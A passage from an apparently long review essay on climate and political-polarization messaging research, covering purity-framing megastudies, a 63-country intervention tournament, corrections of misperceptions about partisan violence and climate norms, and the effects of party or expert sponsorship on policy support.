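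The result for Republicans is less certain. There were only about 360 Republicans per group, the 95% interval ran from 2 to 11 points, and the largest of 17 results usually overstates the true effect. Only about a quarter of participants replied to a follow-up two weeks later, and no treatment had a detectable effect on advocacy by then.

Even if these numbers are accurate, they aren't evidence that the purity frame narrowed the partisan gap. The frame moved Republicans by 7 points and the whole sample by 6, so everyone else must have moved by a similar amount. Neither megastudy, then, provides evidence that purity framing narrows the gap.

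The two studies differ in how the alternative messages performed. In the study by Goldwert and colleagues, many treatments moved Democrats and few moved Republicans, so the typical climate appeal would have widened the gap. The defenders' best argument is that a frame that works equally well in both parties is then worth having because, like Kahan's geoengineering story, it avoids making things worse. The registered report supports this argument less, because the effects of its other messages also varied little by party. Perhaps almost any decent message can shift opinion slightly in both parties, while getting people to act for the climate is easier among those who already see it as their cause.

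Other conservative-sounding frames did less well in Goldwert and colleagues' study. An appeal to protect the American way of life as a patriotic duty did the most to get people to write to their representatives, raising the share who did from 41% to roughly 47%, but it was not among the most effective treatments on the broader measures of advocacy. A message about new technology, jobs, economic growth and better health, themes that might appeal to believers in free enterprise, did no better than the control on any form of advocacy. *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* had already reached a similarly discouraging conclusion about arguments based on green jobs and health.

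Another reply is that researchers should tailor messages to each person's values rather than their politics. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) asked people what they valued most instead of guessing it from their politics. Across three experiments with 3,455 people, climate messages that matched a person's top value modestly increased concern and support for policies, on both the left and the right. Messages that didn't match backfired among moderates and conservatives.

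This supports tailoring messages to people's values, but not the advice to appeal to conservatives through purity. Most conservatives in these experiments, like most liberals, valued care and compassion above all. The matching message for them is therefore an appeal to care, which Feinberg and Willer thought would not move conservatives. A campaign that knows only that someone is conservative would do better to talk about care than purity. This also fits the gap in the original theory, since conservatives can care more about purity than liberals do and still care most about harm.

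*Framing Morality*, a systematic review of experiments on moral appeals, gives the original idea more support. It concludes that moral appeals work better when they fit the audience's ideology, but that non-moral arguments often do as well or better, and that moral ones sometimes backfire. For most research on these frames, no journal had agreed in advance to publish the results even if the frames failed, so the review may be missing failed experiments.

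Moral arguments may also make compromise harder, even when they persuade. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments, with more than 4,700 people in total, on arguments against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral and non-moral arguments both persuaded people, but the moral ones made them see the issue in more moral terms, while the non-moral ones made them see it in less moral terms. People who see an issue as a matter of right and wrong tend to be less willing to compromise on it. Voters who have come to think of pollution as a sin may be more likely to support a climate bill, but also more likely to object if their senator compromises to pass it.

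## Eleven climate interventions tested in 63 countries

Besides making moral appeals, psychologists try to win people over on climate change by asking them to picture a flood in their own town, write to a child, or read about how bad things could get. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 such treatments among 59,440 people in 63 countries.

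The researchers aimed to raise climate belief and action in general, not to bring political opponents closer together. But they had enough participants to also look at who responded to each treatment. Who responds determines whether a successful climate campaign narrows or widens a political divide.

### How the tournament worked

Behavioral scientists proposed 36 treatments, and the organizers narrowed them to 11 by merging some and screening out others. The organizers had planned to test only the best five but kept all 11 because their collaborators rated them so highly. Each treatment could take no more than five minutes on average. Between July 2022 and July 2023, local teams translated the survey and ran it in their own countries. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

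Participants then rated four statements about climate change, such as "Climate change is a global emergency," from 0 (not at all accurate) to 100 (extremely accurate). They rated their support for nine policies, from carbon taxes to protecting forests, on a similar scale. They also said whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and carbon emissions on social media.

The last task required effort: participants could search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to plant a tree for each page a participant finished, up to eight. About half of the participants completed all eight pages, and the project planted 333,333 trees.

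### The leading treatments

The treatment that most increased belief tried to make climate change feel close to home. Participants read about two recent disasters in their region, which for Americans were the 2021 heat wave and the 2017 hurricanes. They picked from a list the parts of their lives that climate change affects, learned that the correct answer was all of them, and wrote about what the consequences would mean for their family and community. Belief rose by 2.3 points, with a likely range of 1.6 to 2.9.

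Support for policies rose most, by 2.6 points, among people who wrote a letter to the future. They thought of a child under five and imagined that child opening the letter around 2055, as an adult with a family. They wrote about what they had done, and still wanted to do, to leave behind a habitable planet.

In the "negative emotion" treatment, participants read a deliberately gloomy text, which said that anyone who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible." Reading it raised willingness to share the climate fact by 12.1%, by far the largest effect in the study. However, agreeing to share a post takes a few seconds, and the fact was about diet, not the dangers the text described.

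No treatment increased tree planting. The three leading treatments reduced it, as did an invitation to "join in" with fellow citizens who were cutting their emissions. These four also took the longest to complete, so participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for completion time, five other treatments appeared to increase planting, but the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. Alternatively, people who had just read about a catastrophe may have seen little point in planting a tree.

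In a linked forecasting study, academics predicted the interventions' effects on belief and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group could predict the effects on tree planting.

### Who responded

Vlasceanu and colleagues also estimated how each treatment's effect varied with a person's initial belief in climate change. Several treatments raised support for climate policies among people who started between about 35 and 90 on the belief scale, but had little effect on skeptics, defined as people who started below 35. The main exception was the letter to a child, which raised support at almost every level of belief. The gloomy text reduced policy support among people who started between 0 and 65. The invitation to join in made the strongest skeptics up to 12% less willing to share the climate fact.

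A treatment that works mainly on people who are already concerned can widen the gap between the parties even if it lowers nobody's support. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans accept that climate change is a serious threat. A message raises support for a carbon tax by 4 points among people who accept this and has no effect on anyone else. Average support then rises by 3.6 points among Democrats and 2 points among Republicans, so the gap grows by 1.6 points. If the message also lowers support by 4 points among people who don't accept the threat, average support rises by 3.2 points among Democrats and doesn't change among Republicans.

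Many treatments raised belief in climate change most among people who were unsure, and a few, including the one about local disasters, raised it even among skeptics. Unsure people gained more partly because someone who already scores 95 can't rise much further. But the pattern also means that a campaign could narrow disagreement about whether climate change is a threat while widening disagreement about what to do. For people who are still uncertain, Vlasceanu recommends talking about local consequences, the effects on their children and the usefulness of collective action, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *the first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024).

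These results depend on a statistical model because the survey didn't ask about belief before the treatments. The researchers inferred each person's initial belief by subtracting the treatment's estimated effect from their later answers. This probably introduced little error, since the average effects on belief were small, but asking people beforehand would have been more reliable.

### Liberals and conservatives

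Skepticism and conservatism overlap but aren't the same. In *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024) analyzed the same experiment by political orientation, using the 51,224 participants in 60 countries who reported theirs. They split each country's sample at its midpoint and called the left half liberal and the right half conservative.

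In the control group, liberals averaged 80.7 on belief and conservatives 74.2. On policy support, liberals averaged 70.5 and conservatives 67.1. These differences are modest partly because the conservative group includes many people near the center and the split treats a mildly conservative Swede and a mildly conservative American as equivalent. They are a poor guide to how far apart committed partisans are in the United States.

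Liberals and conservatives planted almost the same number of trees, 5.02 and 5.09. Belief in climate change predicted planting less well among conservatives than among liberals, so many conservatives apparently planted trees for reasons other than worry about the climate. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues suggest that some may value nature for its purity or prefer planting trees to changing the whole economy.

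The table shows which treatments had a statistically significant effect on each group, compared with the control group. A dash means neither group changed detectably.

| Treatment | Belief | Policy support | Trees planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to a child in the future | Both up | Both up | Both down |
| Letter from one's future self | Both up | Both up | Conservatives down |
| Examples of successful collective action | Both up | Both up | Conservatives down |
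| Recent disasters nearby | Both up | Liberals up | Both down |
| Threat to the national way of life | Both up | Liberals up | Conservatives down |
| Appeal to loyalty, authority and purity | Liberals up | – | – |
| Gloomy text | – | Conservatives down | Both down |
| Invitation to join in | – | – | Both down |
| Share of compatriots who see an emergency | – | – | Conservatives down |
| Agreement of 99% of climate scientists | – | – | Liberals up |
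| Growing public concern | – | – | – |

Three treatments raised belief and policy support on both sides: the two letters and the examples of successful collective action, such as the international effort to restore the ozone layer. The appeal to loyalty, authority and purity, which drew on the research on conservative values, detectably raised belief only among liberals.

When the researchers compared the groups directly, they found no significant difference in how any treatment affected belief, so the results don't show that this appeal works better on liberals. An effect can be detectable in one group but not the other even if it is nearly the same size in both.

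For policy support, they found only one difference, which was that the gloomy text reduced conservatives' support more than liberals'. With 11 comparisons, at least one would look this strong by luck about 30% of the time. The drop in policy support among people with low initial belief makes a real effect more plausible, though it comes from the same data. A campaign that judged its messages by how often people shared them would choose the gloomy text, and might lose conservative support for its policies without noticing.

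The tree-planting results are the clearest evidence that climate messages can widen the divide between liberals and conservatives. The two groups behaved alike when they saw no message, but six of the 11 treatments reduced planting significantly more among conservatives than among liberals. This remained true after the researchers adjusted for time.

Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues suspect that conservatives do less for the environment when someone presents the action as a solution to climate change. But the control group also heard that planting trees is one of the best ways to fight climate change, and conservatives in that group planted as many as liberals did. Perhaps the conservatives who received the interventions objected more to being persuaded than to the subject. The task, searching for numbers on a screen, is also unusual and may not predict how people vote or spend their money.

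The effects varied widely between countries. Telling people how many of their compatriots see climate change as an emergency raised belief by 5% in the United States and Denmark but lowered it by 7% in Romania. The leading treatments had much stronger effects on belief and policy support in the United States and similar countries than globally. Campaigners can use an online tool to look up results for narrower groups. Vlasceanu and colleagues give the example of highly educated American conservatives, whose policy support rose by 18% after they wrote the letter from their future self. They recommend testing any such result again before relying on it.

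### Conservatives who accept the problem

An American tournament helps separate ideology from skepticism. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 treatments on 7,624 adults and measured their intentions to take 12 kinds of action, such as eating vegan meals or volunteering. The main analysis left out people who deny climate change, and two critics, Loh and Ren, warned that the treatments might backfire with that group.

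The team's *Reply to Loh and Ren* (2025) included these people again and found no significant backfire. Among people who called themselves very conservative, five treatments increased intentions to act, including the letter to a child and an exercise based on each person's most important moral value. Among people who strongly doubted climate change, none of the 17 treatments had a detectable effect, and most estimates were slightly below zero.

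This suggests that doubt about the danger is a bigger obstacle than conservatism. A conservative who accepts that a risk is real may respond to the same message that a liberal does. But the evidence is thin, because the sample contained few very conservative people and few deniers, and in the overall tests the treatments' effects did not differ significantly by ideology or belief.

### From planting trees to political advocacy

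A person can plant a tree alone, but passing a climate law requires people to organize and pressure politicians. The 2026 megastudy by Goldwert and colleagues, in which a purity appeal increased donations, tested 17 treatments meant to encourage such collective action. Its 31,324 American participants roughly matched the US population in age, race and ethnicity, although 60% were women. The control group watched a five-minute video about tying knots, which was about as long as a typical treatment, so differences in length were less of a problem than in the global study.

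The most consistently effective treatment combined evidence that collective action works with a message that it feels good. According to Goldwert and Vlasceanu, participants answered questions about whether sharing a video, writing to an official, donating or marching can help fight climate change, and then learned that each one can. They read about the Sunrise Movement, a group of climate activists that helped advance federal climate policy. Finally, they recalled or imagined making friends through climate action.

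This intervention raised public advocacy by 10 points on a 100-point scale that combined newsletter sign-ups, video sharing, and commitments to march and to talk about the climate. It raised political advocacy, which included signing a petition and writing to a representative, by 6 points. These effects are large for a five-minute treatment, but the treatment had just praised several of the actions that the survey then offered. Some of the outcomes were also promises that were easy to make. In the control group, 65% were likely to commit to attending a climate march, while only 19% said they had signed a petition when given the chance.

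Among Democrats, the same treatment did best on both measures, raising public advocacy by 9 points and political advocacy by 4. The letter to a child raised their financial advocacy by 7 points. Few treatments had a detectable effect on Republicans, perhaps partly because each group had only about 360 Republicans, compared with 560 Democrats.

The leading treatment may not have favored Democrats. Its effects in the whole sample were at least as large as among Democrats, so the other participants must have moved by a similar amount. They included independents and people who left before stating their party, so this doesn't establish how far Republicans moved. According to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), both this treatment and the purity appeal got Republicans to take financial action.

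Slight differences in dropout rates between groups are another reason for caution. If a demanding treatment drives away people who don't care about the climate, those who remain will look more committed. Under stricter assumptions about who left, several of the weaker effects were no longer significant, but the collective action treatment and the purity appeal still worked.

Appeals to guilt over America's past emissions had no detectable effect on any kind of advocacy. Vlasceanu told The Stanford Daily she had long assumed "you would need to scare people into action," but said this doesn't work for collective action. Combining frightening predictions with possible solutions worked less well than promising people friendship and success.

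## Correcting what people believe about the other side

Someone who worries about climate change may never mention it to her neighbors if she thinks most of them would disagree. A poll of her neighbors might lead her to speak up, but more evidence about the climate wouldn't. Misperception correction tells people what others actually believe.

### Three false beliefs

People commonly overestimate how many of the other party's supporters favor extreme policies (Markant, Sah and colleagues, 2025). Researchers call the wider pattern false polarization, which *How the manner in which data is visualized affects and corrects (mis)perceptions* defines as overestimating both how much political opponents disagree and how consistent their ideologies are.

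People can also be wrong about what the other party thinks of them and would do to them. A Democrat may believe that Republicans hate Democrats more than they do. *Why partisans feel hated* calls this belief an animosity meta-perception. She may also believe that Republicans would accept violence against Democrats.

Finally, people can be wrong about what the public as a whole supports. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a majority think they are in the minority. Those people may then stay silent, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

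Correcting one of these beliefs doesn't necessarily change the others. For example, a Democrat who learns that many Republicans like solar farms doesn't learn whether they would accept losing an election. Corrections about what the other party wants have had weak results so far. One of them, the policy overlap treatment in the Strengthening Democracy megastudy, made people slightly less supportive of cooperation.

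### A majority that thinks it is a minority

Americans greatly underestimate public support for climate policy. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults in spring 2021 what percentage of the country was worried about climate change or supported particular policies. They compared the guesses with Yale polls from the same year, which used the same survey company and described the policies in the same words.

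| | Actual share of Americans | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about the climate | 66% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax that pays for cuts in other taxes | 67% | 37% |
| Support solar and wind power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Depending on the question, 79% to 88% of participants guessed too low. People in every state underestimated support for the policies by at least 20 percentage points on average. Education made almost no difference, with people who had a doctorate off by 27 points and those who never finished high school off by 28.

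Some of this error could come from a general tendency to guess too close to 50%, underestimating large shares and overestimating small ones. But that tendency alone would produce guesses between 50% and the true figure, and these averages were all below 50%. The average guesses for the whole country were about as low as actual support among Republicans, and for the carbon tax and energy on public land they were even lower than Republican support.

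Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats'. Accurate figures would therefore surprise Republicans more, so a correction might narrow the party gap as well as raise support. Sparkman and colleagues measured the misperception but didn't try to correct it, so their results can't show whether a correction would have these effects.

People may also be guessing about something other than poll responses. Telling a pollster that you support a carbon tax doesn't commit you to paying it. Someone who guesses 37% may be thinking of how Americans would vote if the tax were on the ballot, and might be less wrong about that.

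### Fear of what opponents would do

The best-known study on correcting beliefs about opponents is about political violence. In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) found that partisans overestimated the other side's support for violence, or its willingness to take part, by 245% to 442%, so their guesses were about three and a half to five and a half times the true figures. Democrats and Republicans were equally mistaken.

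A later preprint, *Democrats overestimate Republicans’ support for political violence more than vice versa*, disagrees about how the two parties compare but also reports large errors. Democrats guessed that 29.6% of Republicans supported political violence, but only 1.8% of Republicans said they did. Such errors look especially large in relative terms because the true figures are low.

Mernyk and colleagues then ran two experiments in which some participants saw their own guesses next to the other party's real answers. They found that the correction reduced support for violence by 34% in one experiment and willingness to engage in it by 44% in the other. The people whose guesses had been furthest off changed most, as we would expect if the false belief was part of the cause.

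About a month later, the researchers surveyed participants from the second experiment again, and those who had seen the correction were still less willing to engage in violence. The effect lasted unusually long for a treatment of this kind.

The correction did not make people like the other party more. It seems to have worked by making opponents seem less threatening. Willer suggested much the same explanation for why a similar correction reduced support for undemocratic practices. However, the experiment on support for violence included only strong partisans and did not pay them for accurate guesses. People guess more accurately about opponents when researchers pay them for accuracy, so some of the apparent misperception may be people venting rather than reporting what they believe.

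### State legislators

Politicians are a more important audience because voters follow the party cues in their statements. Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 534 state legislators in the summer of 2022 for *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators’ support for undemocratic practices*. This appears to be the experiment on politicians that Willer described. Each legislator guessed how an average voter from their own party or the other party would answer questions about animosity, undemocratic practices and partisan violence. The researchers randomly chose which party each legislator guessed about and whether they then saw the real answers.

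Public support for undemocratic practices averaged 26.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, and legislators' own support averaged 11.2. Legislators guessed 48.1 for the other party's voters and 19.4 for their own party's, so they greatly overestimated support among their opponents' voters and somewhat underestimated it among their own.

Seeing the other party's real answers lowered the legislators' own support for undemocratic practices by 31%, from 11.3 to 7.8. Their animosity fell from 64.4 to 59.6, though chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time. Their support for violence did not change significantly.

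These numbers are encouraging, but only 7.8% of the legislators the researchers contacted took part, and those who did may be more open to new information than those who didn't. The researchers also measured what legislators said in private, and a legislator who privately rejects an unfair voting rule may still vote for it if party leaders want it.

### When someone disputes the correction

Participants in these experiments saw only a poll. Outside an experiment, somebody usually has a reason to challenge good news about the other side. James Druckman, who led the study of legislators, tested the effect of such challenges in *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy* (2022).

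He assigned 1,384 partisans to four groups. One group saw no correction, and another saw a correction modeled on the one Mernyk and colleagues used. A third saw the correction and also read, in a short paragraph, that polls can be unreliable and had performed badly in the 2020 election. The fourth saw the correction and unflattering evidence about the other party. Democrats in that group read, for example, that most Republicans believed the January 6 rioters were protecting democracy, and Republicans read that most Democrats had supported the protests against police after George Floyd's death.

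| What people saw | Support for partisan violence | Support for undemocratic practices |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.9 | 27.9 |
| Correction | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Correction and doubts about polls | 14.5 | 26.1 |
| Correction and contrary evidence | 12.8 | 24.4 |

The correction alone worked about as well as it had in earlier studies. Adding the paragraph about polls removed nearly all of the correction's effect on both outcomes. Adding the contrary evidence left a little more of the effect, including about a third of the effect on undemocratic practices. Neither addition was false, so a politician could undo a correction without lying, by reminding people that polls can be wrong or by citing a less flattering poll.

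Other researchers doubt that corrections work reliably even when nobody disputes them. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (Dias, Aarslew and colleagues, 2024) pooled 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and found weak evidence that corrections work. In new experiments with 2,846 people, the researchers changed what participants believed about the other party's demographics, its policy views and its support for undemocratic practices. These changes had no consistent effect on animosity or on support for violence or undemocratic practices.

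Some participants also saw false statistics that made the other party look worse than they had thought. They believed the statistics but became no more hostile and no more willing to break democratic rules. If beliefs about opponents were a major cause of these attitudes, believing the statistics should have made them worse.

Dias and colleagues also tracked 9,810 people and found that their perceptions of the other party varied a great deal over time. They conclude that people hold these beliefs weakly, and that for many people normal fluctuations would outweigh the effect of any correction within a month. This seems to conflict with the effect that Mernyk and colleagues measured after one month. A direct measurement normally deserves more weight than an inference from fluctuating beliefs, but this one comes from a single follow-up. In the Strengthening Democracy megastudy, the effects on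 support for undemocratic practices had almost disappeared after two weeks.

Researchers may also have been correcting beliefs about the wrong group. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* summarizes work by You and Lee, who argue that people take their cue from how hostile they think their own side is. Partisans seem to feel pressure from their own side to hate the other party more than most of them personally want to. In a pilot experiment, correcting partisans' exaggerated beliefs about their own side reduced animosity and support for violence. The survey of legislators fits this idea, since their support for undemocratic practices correlated more strongly with what they thought their own voters wanted (0.53) than with what they thought the other party's voters wanted (0.31).

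### From a corrected belief to a changed position

Violence and election rules differ from the risk issues where a correction would have to change what people want done. On those issues, people first have to believe the new figure and then expect something different of others, such as that their neighbors would go along with a new rule. Then they have to change their own position or act differently.

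People usually update the specific belief that a correction targets. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people, some of whom read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The experiment corrected a belief about scientists rather than fellow citizens, but it is useful because it measured how far the effect of a single fact spread.

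The message made people's estimates of the scientific consensus more accurate by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. It raised their belief that climate change is happening by only 0.06 standard deviations and their belief that humans cause it by 0.10. Worry rose by about 0.05. Support for public action rose by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

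The effect on estimates of the consensus was 0.47, meaning that the average person who read the message gave a higher estimate than about 68% of those who didn't. The effect on support for public action was much smaller, at 0.02, so the average reader supported it more strongly than about 51% of non-readers. If the message had no effect, both figures would be 50%.

The message did not backfire on the political right, where people corrected their estimates slightly more than those on the left, mainly because they started further from the truth. Among people who started with the same estimate, those on the left moved more. The participants were unusually educated (68% held a university degree), and their estimates already averaged about 85% before they read the message, so a less informed audience might have moved further.

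In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) tested a correction of beliefs about fellow citizens with 3,653 people in 11 countries. Participants in every country underestimated how many of their compatriots believe that humans are at least partly causing climate change. The gap ranged from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. The researchers told half the participants the real figure, whereas many earlier experiments had used invented ones. Invented figures can make the public look more united than it is and so exaggerate what an honest campaign could achieve.

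The researchers analyzed only the responses of people who already believed in human-caused climate change, and the correction had almost no effect on them. They became no more willing to change how they live, and they gave government action no higher priority. They may have become slightly more willing to share their opinion with strangers, by 0.05 standard deviations, but the uncertainty range includes zero.

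People probably did believe the corrected figure. Geiger and colleagues checked this in a small follow-up with 219 Brazilians, whose estimates of the consensus rose by 10.8 points after they saw the correction. But in the main study, participants' estimate of how many compatriots would change their lifestyles rose by only 1.5 points, and their estimate of how many wanted government to make the climate a high priority rose by 1.4. Neither increase was statistically significant. People seem to have learned that others share their belief without concluding that others would act on it.

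### An exception involving real money

Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*. They first surveyed 2,000 American adults, 79% of whom thought people in the United States should try to fight global warming. The average guess at that share was 61%. In April 2021 they told some of another 6,000 adults the true figure, and told others that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming. Each participant then divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out some participants' choices.

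Learning what others think people should do raised the average donation by $16 (6.3%), and learning what others do raised it by $12 (4.7%). Learning either fact also raised support for climate policies, such as a carbon tax.

The effects were largest among people who doubted human-caused climate change. Without a correction, believers gave $142 more than skeptics. Telling people how many Americans try to fight global warming cut that difference by 27%, or about $38. This correction both raised average giving and narrowed the divide. Few treatments in earlier sections did both, and those that narrowed the divide often did so partly by lowering enthusiasm on one side. The divide in this study is between believers and skeptics rather than Democrats and Republicans, although those groups overlap.

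This result and the one from 11 countries may be compatible. Geiger and colleagues analyzed only believers, while Andre and colleagues found their largest effects among skeptics. Geiger and colleagues also told people only what others believe, leaving them to infer what others would do. Andre and colleagues told people directly what others do or think everyone should do, so people didn't have to make that inference. A campaign choosing between the two approaches would do better with the direct one.

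Whether the donations rose because people corrected a mistake is less clear. If that were the whole explanation, people who had guessed too high should have given less after learning the truth, but their donations also appeared to rise slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Being told that most Americans care about global warming may make people somewhat more generous whatever they believed before. Skeptics responded more than others, and not only because their guesses were further off. Andre and colleagues cautiously suggest that skeptics tend to put more weight on loyalty to their own community and so care more about what fellow Americans do.

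Other messages about what people think or do have had mixed results across countries. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* examines three such messages from the global climate tournament. None raised belief in climate change, and only the one about growing public concern raised support for policies. All three kinds of message had worked in earlier American studies, so Andre and colleagues' success may not carry over to other countries.

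### When the truth is no comfort

A correction can help only if the truth is better than what people believe. The 27-country experiment also tested a second message, which added that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. This message didn't increase belief, worry or support any more than the first message alone. One likely reason is that participants had already guessed about 84%, so there was little to correct.

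Correcting beliefs about the other party can reduce polarization only if the true gap between the parties is smaller than people think, as it is on democratic norms. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* reports that majorities of both parties oppose every violation of these norms it covered, and that the largest difference between the parties was 5.2 points. These figures should reassure people who think the other party is full of would-be autocrats.

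On climate science, the parties really are far apart. Only a third of Republicans in the control areas of Goldberg's video campaign said global warming is real. That figure would pleasantly surprise Democrats who had guessed 20%, but an honest campaign would also have to show it to those who had guessed 50%, and they would learn that the divide is wider than they thought.

A campaign could avoid the problem by reporting national opinion. If 95% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a rule and the parties are the same size, the campaign can truthfully say that about two-thirds of partisans support it. That may be enough for someone who cares what Americans in general think. But if You and Lee are right that people look mainly to their own side, a Republican will want to know what other Republicans think, and most of them don't support the rule.

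An accurate correction can also become false if the parties later diverge. Suppose a poll finds that 70% of each party supports a safety rule, while each side thinks only 40% of the other does. Publishing the poll would probably do some good. But if one party's leaders then attacked the rule and their supporters' approval fell to 40%, the published figure for that party would be wrong and the other party's estimate would be right. For AI too, a correction is worth trying only on questions that don't yet divide the parties as much as people think.

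## Policies sponsored by one party or by both

News reports usually name the party behind a proposal, so people who look to their own side for guidance can find it without seeing a poll. Researchers can isolate the effect of this cue by describing the same policy to everyone and changing only the named sponsor.

### The same climate policy from either party

Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, describe an early experiment that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported in 2003. Cohen showed students either a generous or a stringent welfare policy and told them that 95% of one party's House members supported it, along with 10% of the other's. Liberal students favored whichever policy the Democrats supported, and conservative students favored whichever the Republicans supported.

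Van Boven and colleagues ran a similar study with 1,056 Americans in 2014. Each participant read about one of two ways to charge for carbon emissions. Cap-and-trade, which prominent Democrats had championed, limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit. A revenue-neutral carbon tax, which some leading conservatives preferred, taxes emissions and lowers other taxes to match. Some participants read that House Democrats had proposed the policy and Republicans opposed it, and the rest read the reverse. All participants then rated their support for the policy from −3 to +3.

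| Who proposed the policy | Democrats' support | Republicans' support | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1.45 | −0.07 | 1.52 |
| Republicans | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

The party sponsoring a policy affected participants' support more than the policy's design did. Participants liked the carbon tax 0.33 points more than cap-and-trade. The tax was supposed to suit conservatives, but Republicans didn't favor it any more than Democrats did. Doubts about climate change don't explain the sponsor's effect, since it remained when the researchers accounted for them. About 70% of the Republicans leaned toward accepting climate change, meaning that their average answer to four questions was above neutral.

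Republican sponsorship almost closed the gap between the parties without lowering overall support. With the two parties weighted equally, average support was 0.76 for a Republican proposal and 0.69 for a Democratic one. But nearly half of the narrowing came from lower support among Democrats. Van Boven and colleagues warn against reading too much into the contrast between the two rows, because people may divide more over Democratic proposals in general, or only over Democratic proposals to put a price on carbon.

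The sponsor also affected whether people agreed to e-mail their representative in support of a policy. Among Democrats, 43% agreed when the proposal was Democratic and 30% when it was Republican. Among Republicans, 30% agreed when the proposal was Republican and 22% when it was Democratic.

When Van Boven and colleagues asked what a good citizen should do, 86% said the content of a policy should count for more than the parties' positions. People can meet that standard if they have a reason to. In a 2014 experiment on a 2007 energy law, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook told some participants that they would have to justify their opinions. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen and Druckman, 2015) reports that those participants judged the law by its content and were no longer swayed by its sponsor. Most voters never have to explain their view of an energy law, so the sponsoring party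 will usually still influence them.

### Overestimating other people's loyalty

Barack Obama said in 2016 that if he proposed something word for word from the Republican platform, 80 to 90% of Republican voters would immediately oppose it. The reaction in the climate experiment was much milder, with Republicans neutral on average about policies they believed came from Democrats.

Most people seem to share Obama's expectation. Van Boven and colleagues also asked participants to guess how the average Democrat and the average Republican would rate the policy. Participants guessed that Republicans would rate Democratic proposals −0.82 on average, but the actual average was −0.07. They guessed that Democrats would rate Republican proposals −0.05, but the actual average was 0.85. Their guesses were much closer for how Democrats and Republicans would rate proposals from their own party.

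Participants guessed that switching the sponsor would move the average Democrat by 1.60 points and the average Republican by 1.75. The actual shifts were 0.60 and 0.74. So participants were right that people follow their party, but they thought the effect was more than twice as large as it was.

As with other cases of pluralistic ignorance, this mistake could keep people quiet about policies they like. Participants' guesses about their own party statistically explained much of the sponsor's effect on their own support, while their guesses about the other party explained little. This fits You and Lee's argument that people take their cue mainly from their own side. But people also tend to assume that others think as they do, which could produce the same pattern. Van Boven and colleagues recommend correcting the exaggerated guesses but did not test this.

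### Coalitions and experts in seven countries

In the climate experiment, one party always opposed the policy. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*, by Flores, Cole and colleagues, examined what happens when both parties support a policy. It surveyed 12,955 people in August 2020, including 3,318 Americans and about 1,500 to 2,000 people in each of Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

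Participants read one of two plans for distancing and lockdowns. One put public health ahead of the economy and lasted 18 months, and the other put the economy first and lasted six. The researchers attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts, including the World Health Organization. The table shows average support, again from −3 to +3, among people who leaned toward one side or the other.

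| Who proposed the plan | Average support |
|---|---|
| Politicians from the person's own side | 1.00 |
| Experts | 0.99 |
| A coalition of both sides | 0.93 |
| Politicians from the other side | 0.66 |

People supported the plan from the coalition of both sides' politicians about as much as a plan from their own side, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Support fell by about a third of a point when the other side's politicians were the only sponsors.

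Liberals' support averaged 1.05 for liberal politicians' plans and 0.66 for conservative politicians' plans. Conservatives' support averaged 0.93 for conservative politicians' plans and 0.66 for liberal politicians' plans. The two groups therefore differed by 0.39 points when liberal politicians sponsored the plan and by 0.27 when conservative politicians did. If the groups were equally large, the published averages imply that liberals were still about 0.2 points more supportive than conservatives when a coalition or a panel of experts was the sponsor. These sponsors narrowed the gap somewhat and raised overall support from 0.78 to 0.96.

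These are small changes on a scale from −3 to +3. The content of the plan made a bigger difference, with the health plan averaging 1.26 and the economic plan 0.49. Perhaps people find it easier to form an opinion about an extra year of lockdown than about the difference between a carbon tax and a permit market. The sponsor's effect was largest in Sweden and Italy, and there was no sign of it in the United Kingdom. The effect in the United States was not significantly larger than the average.

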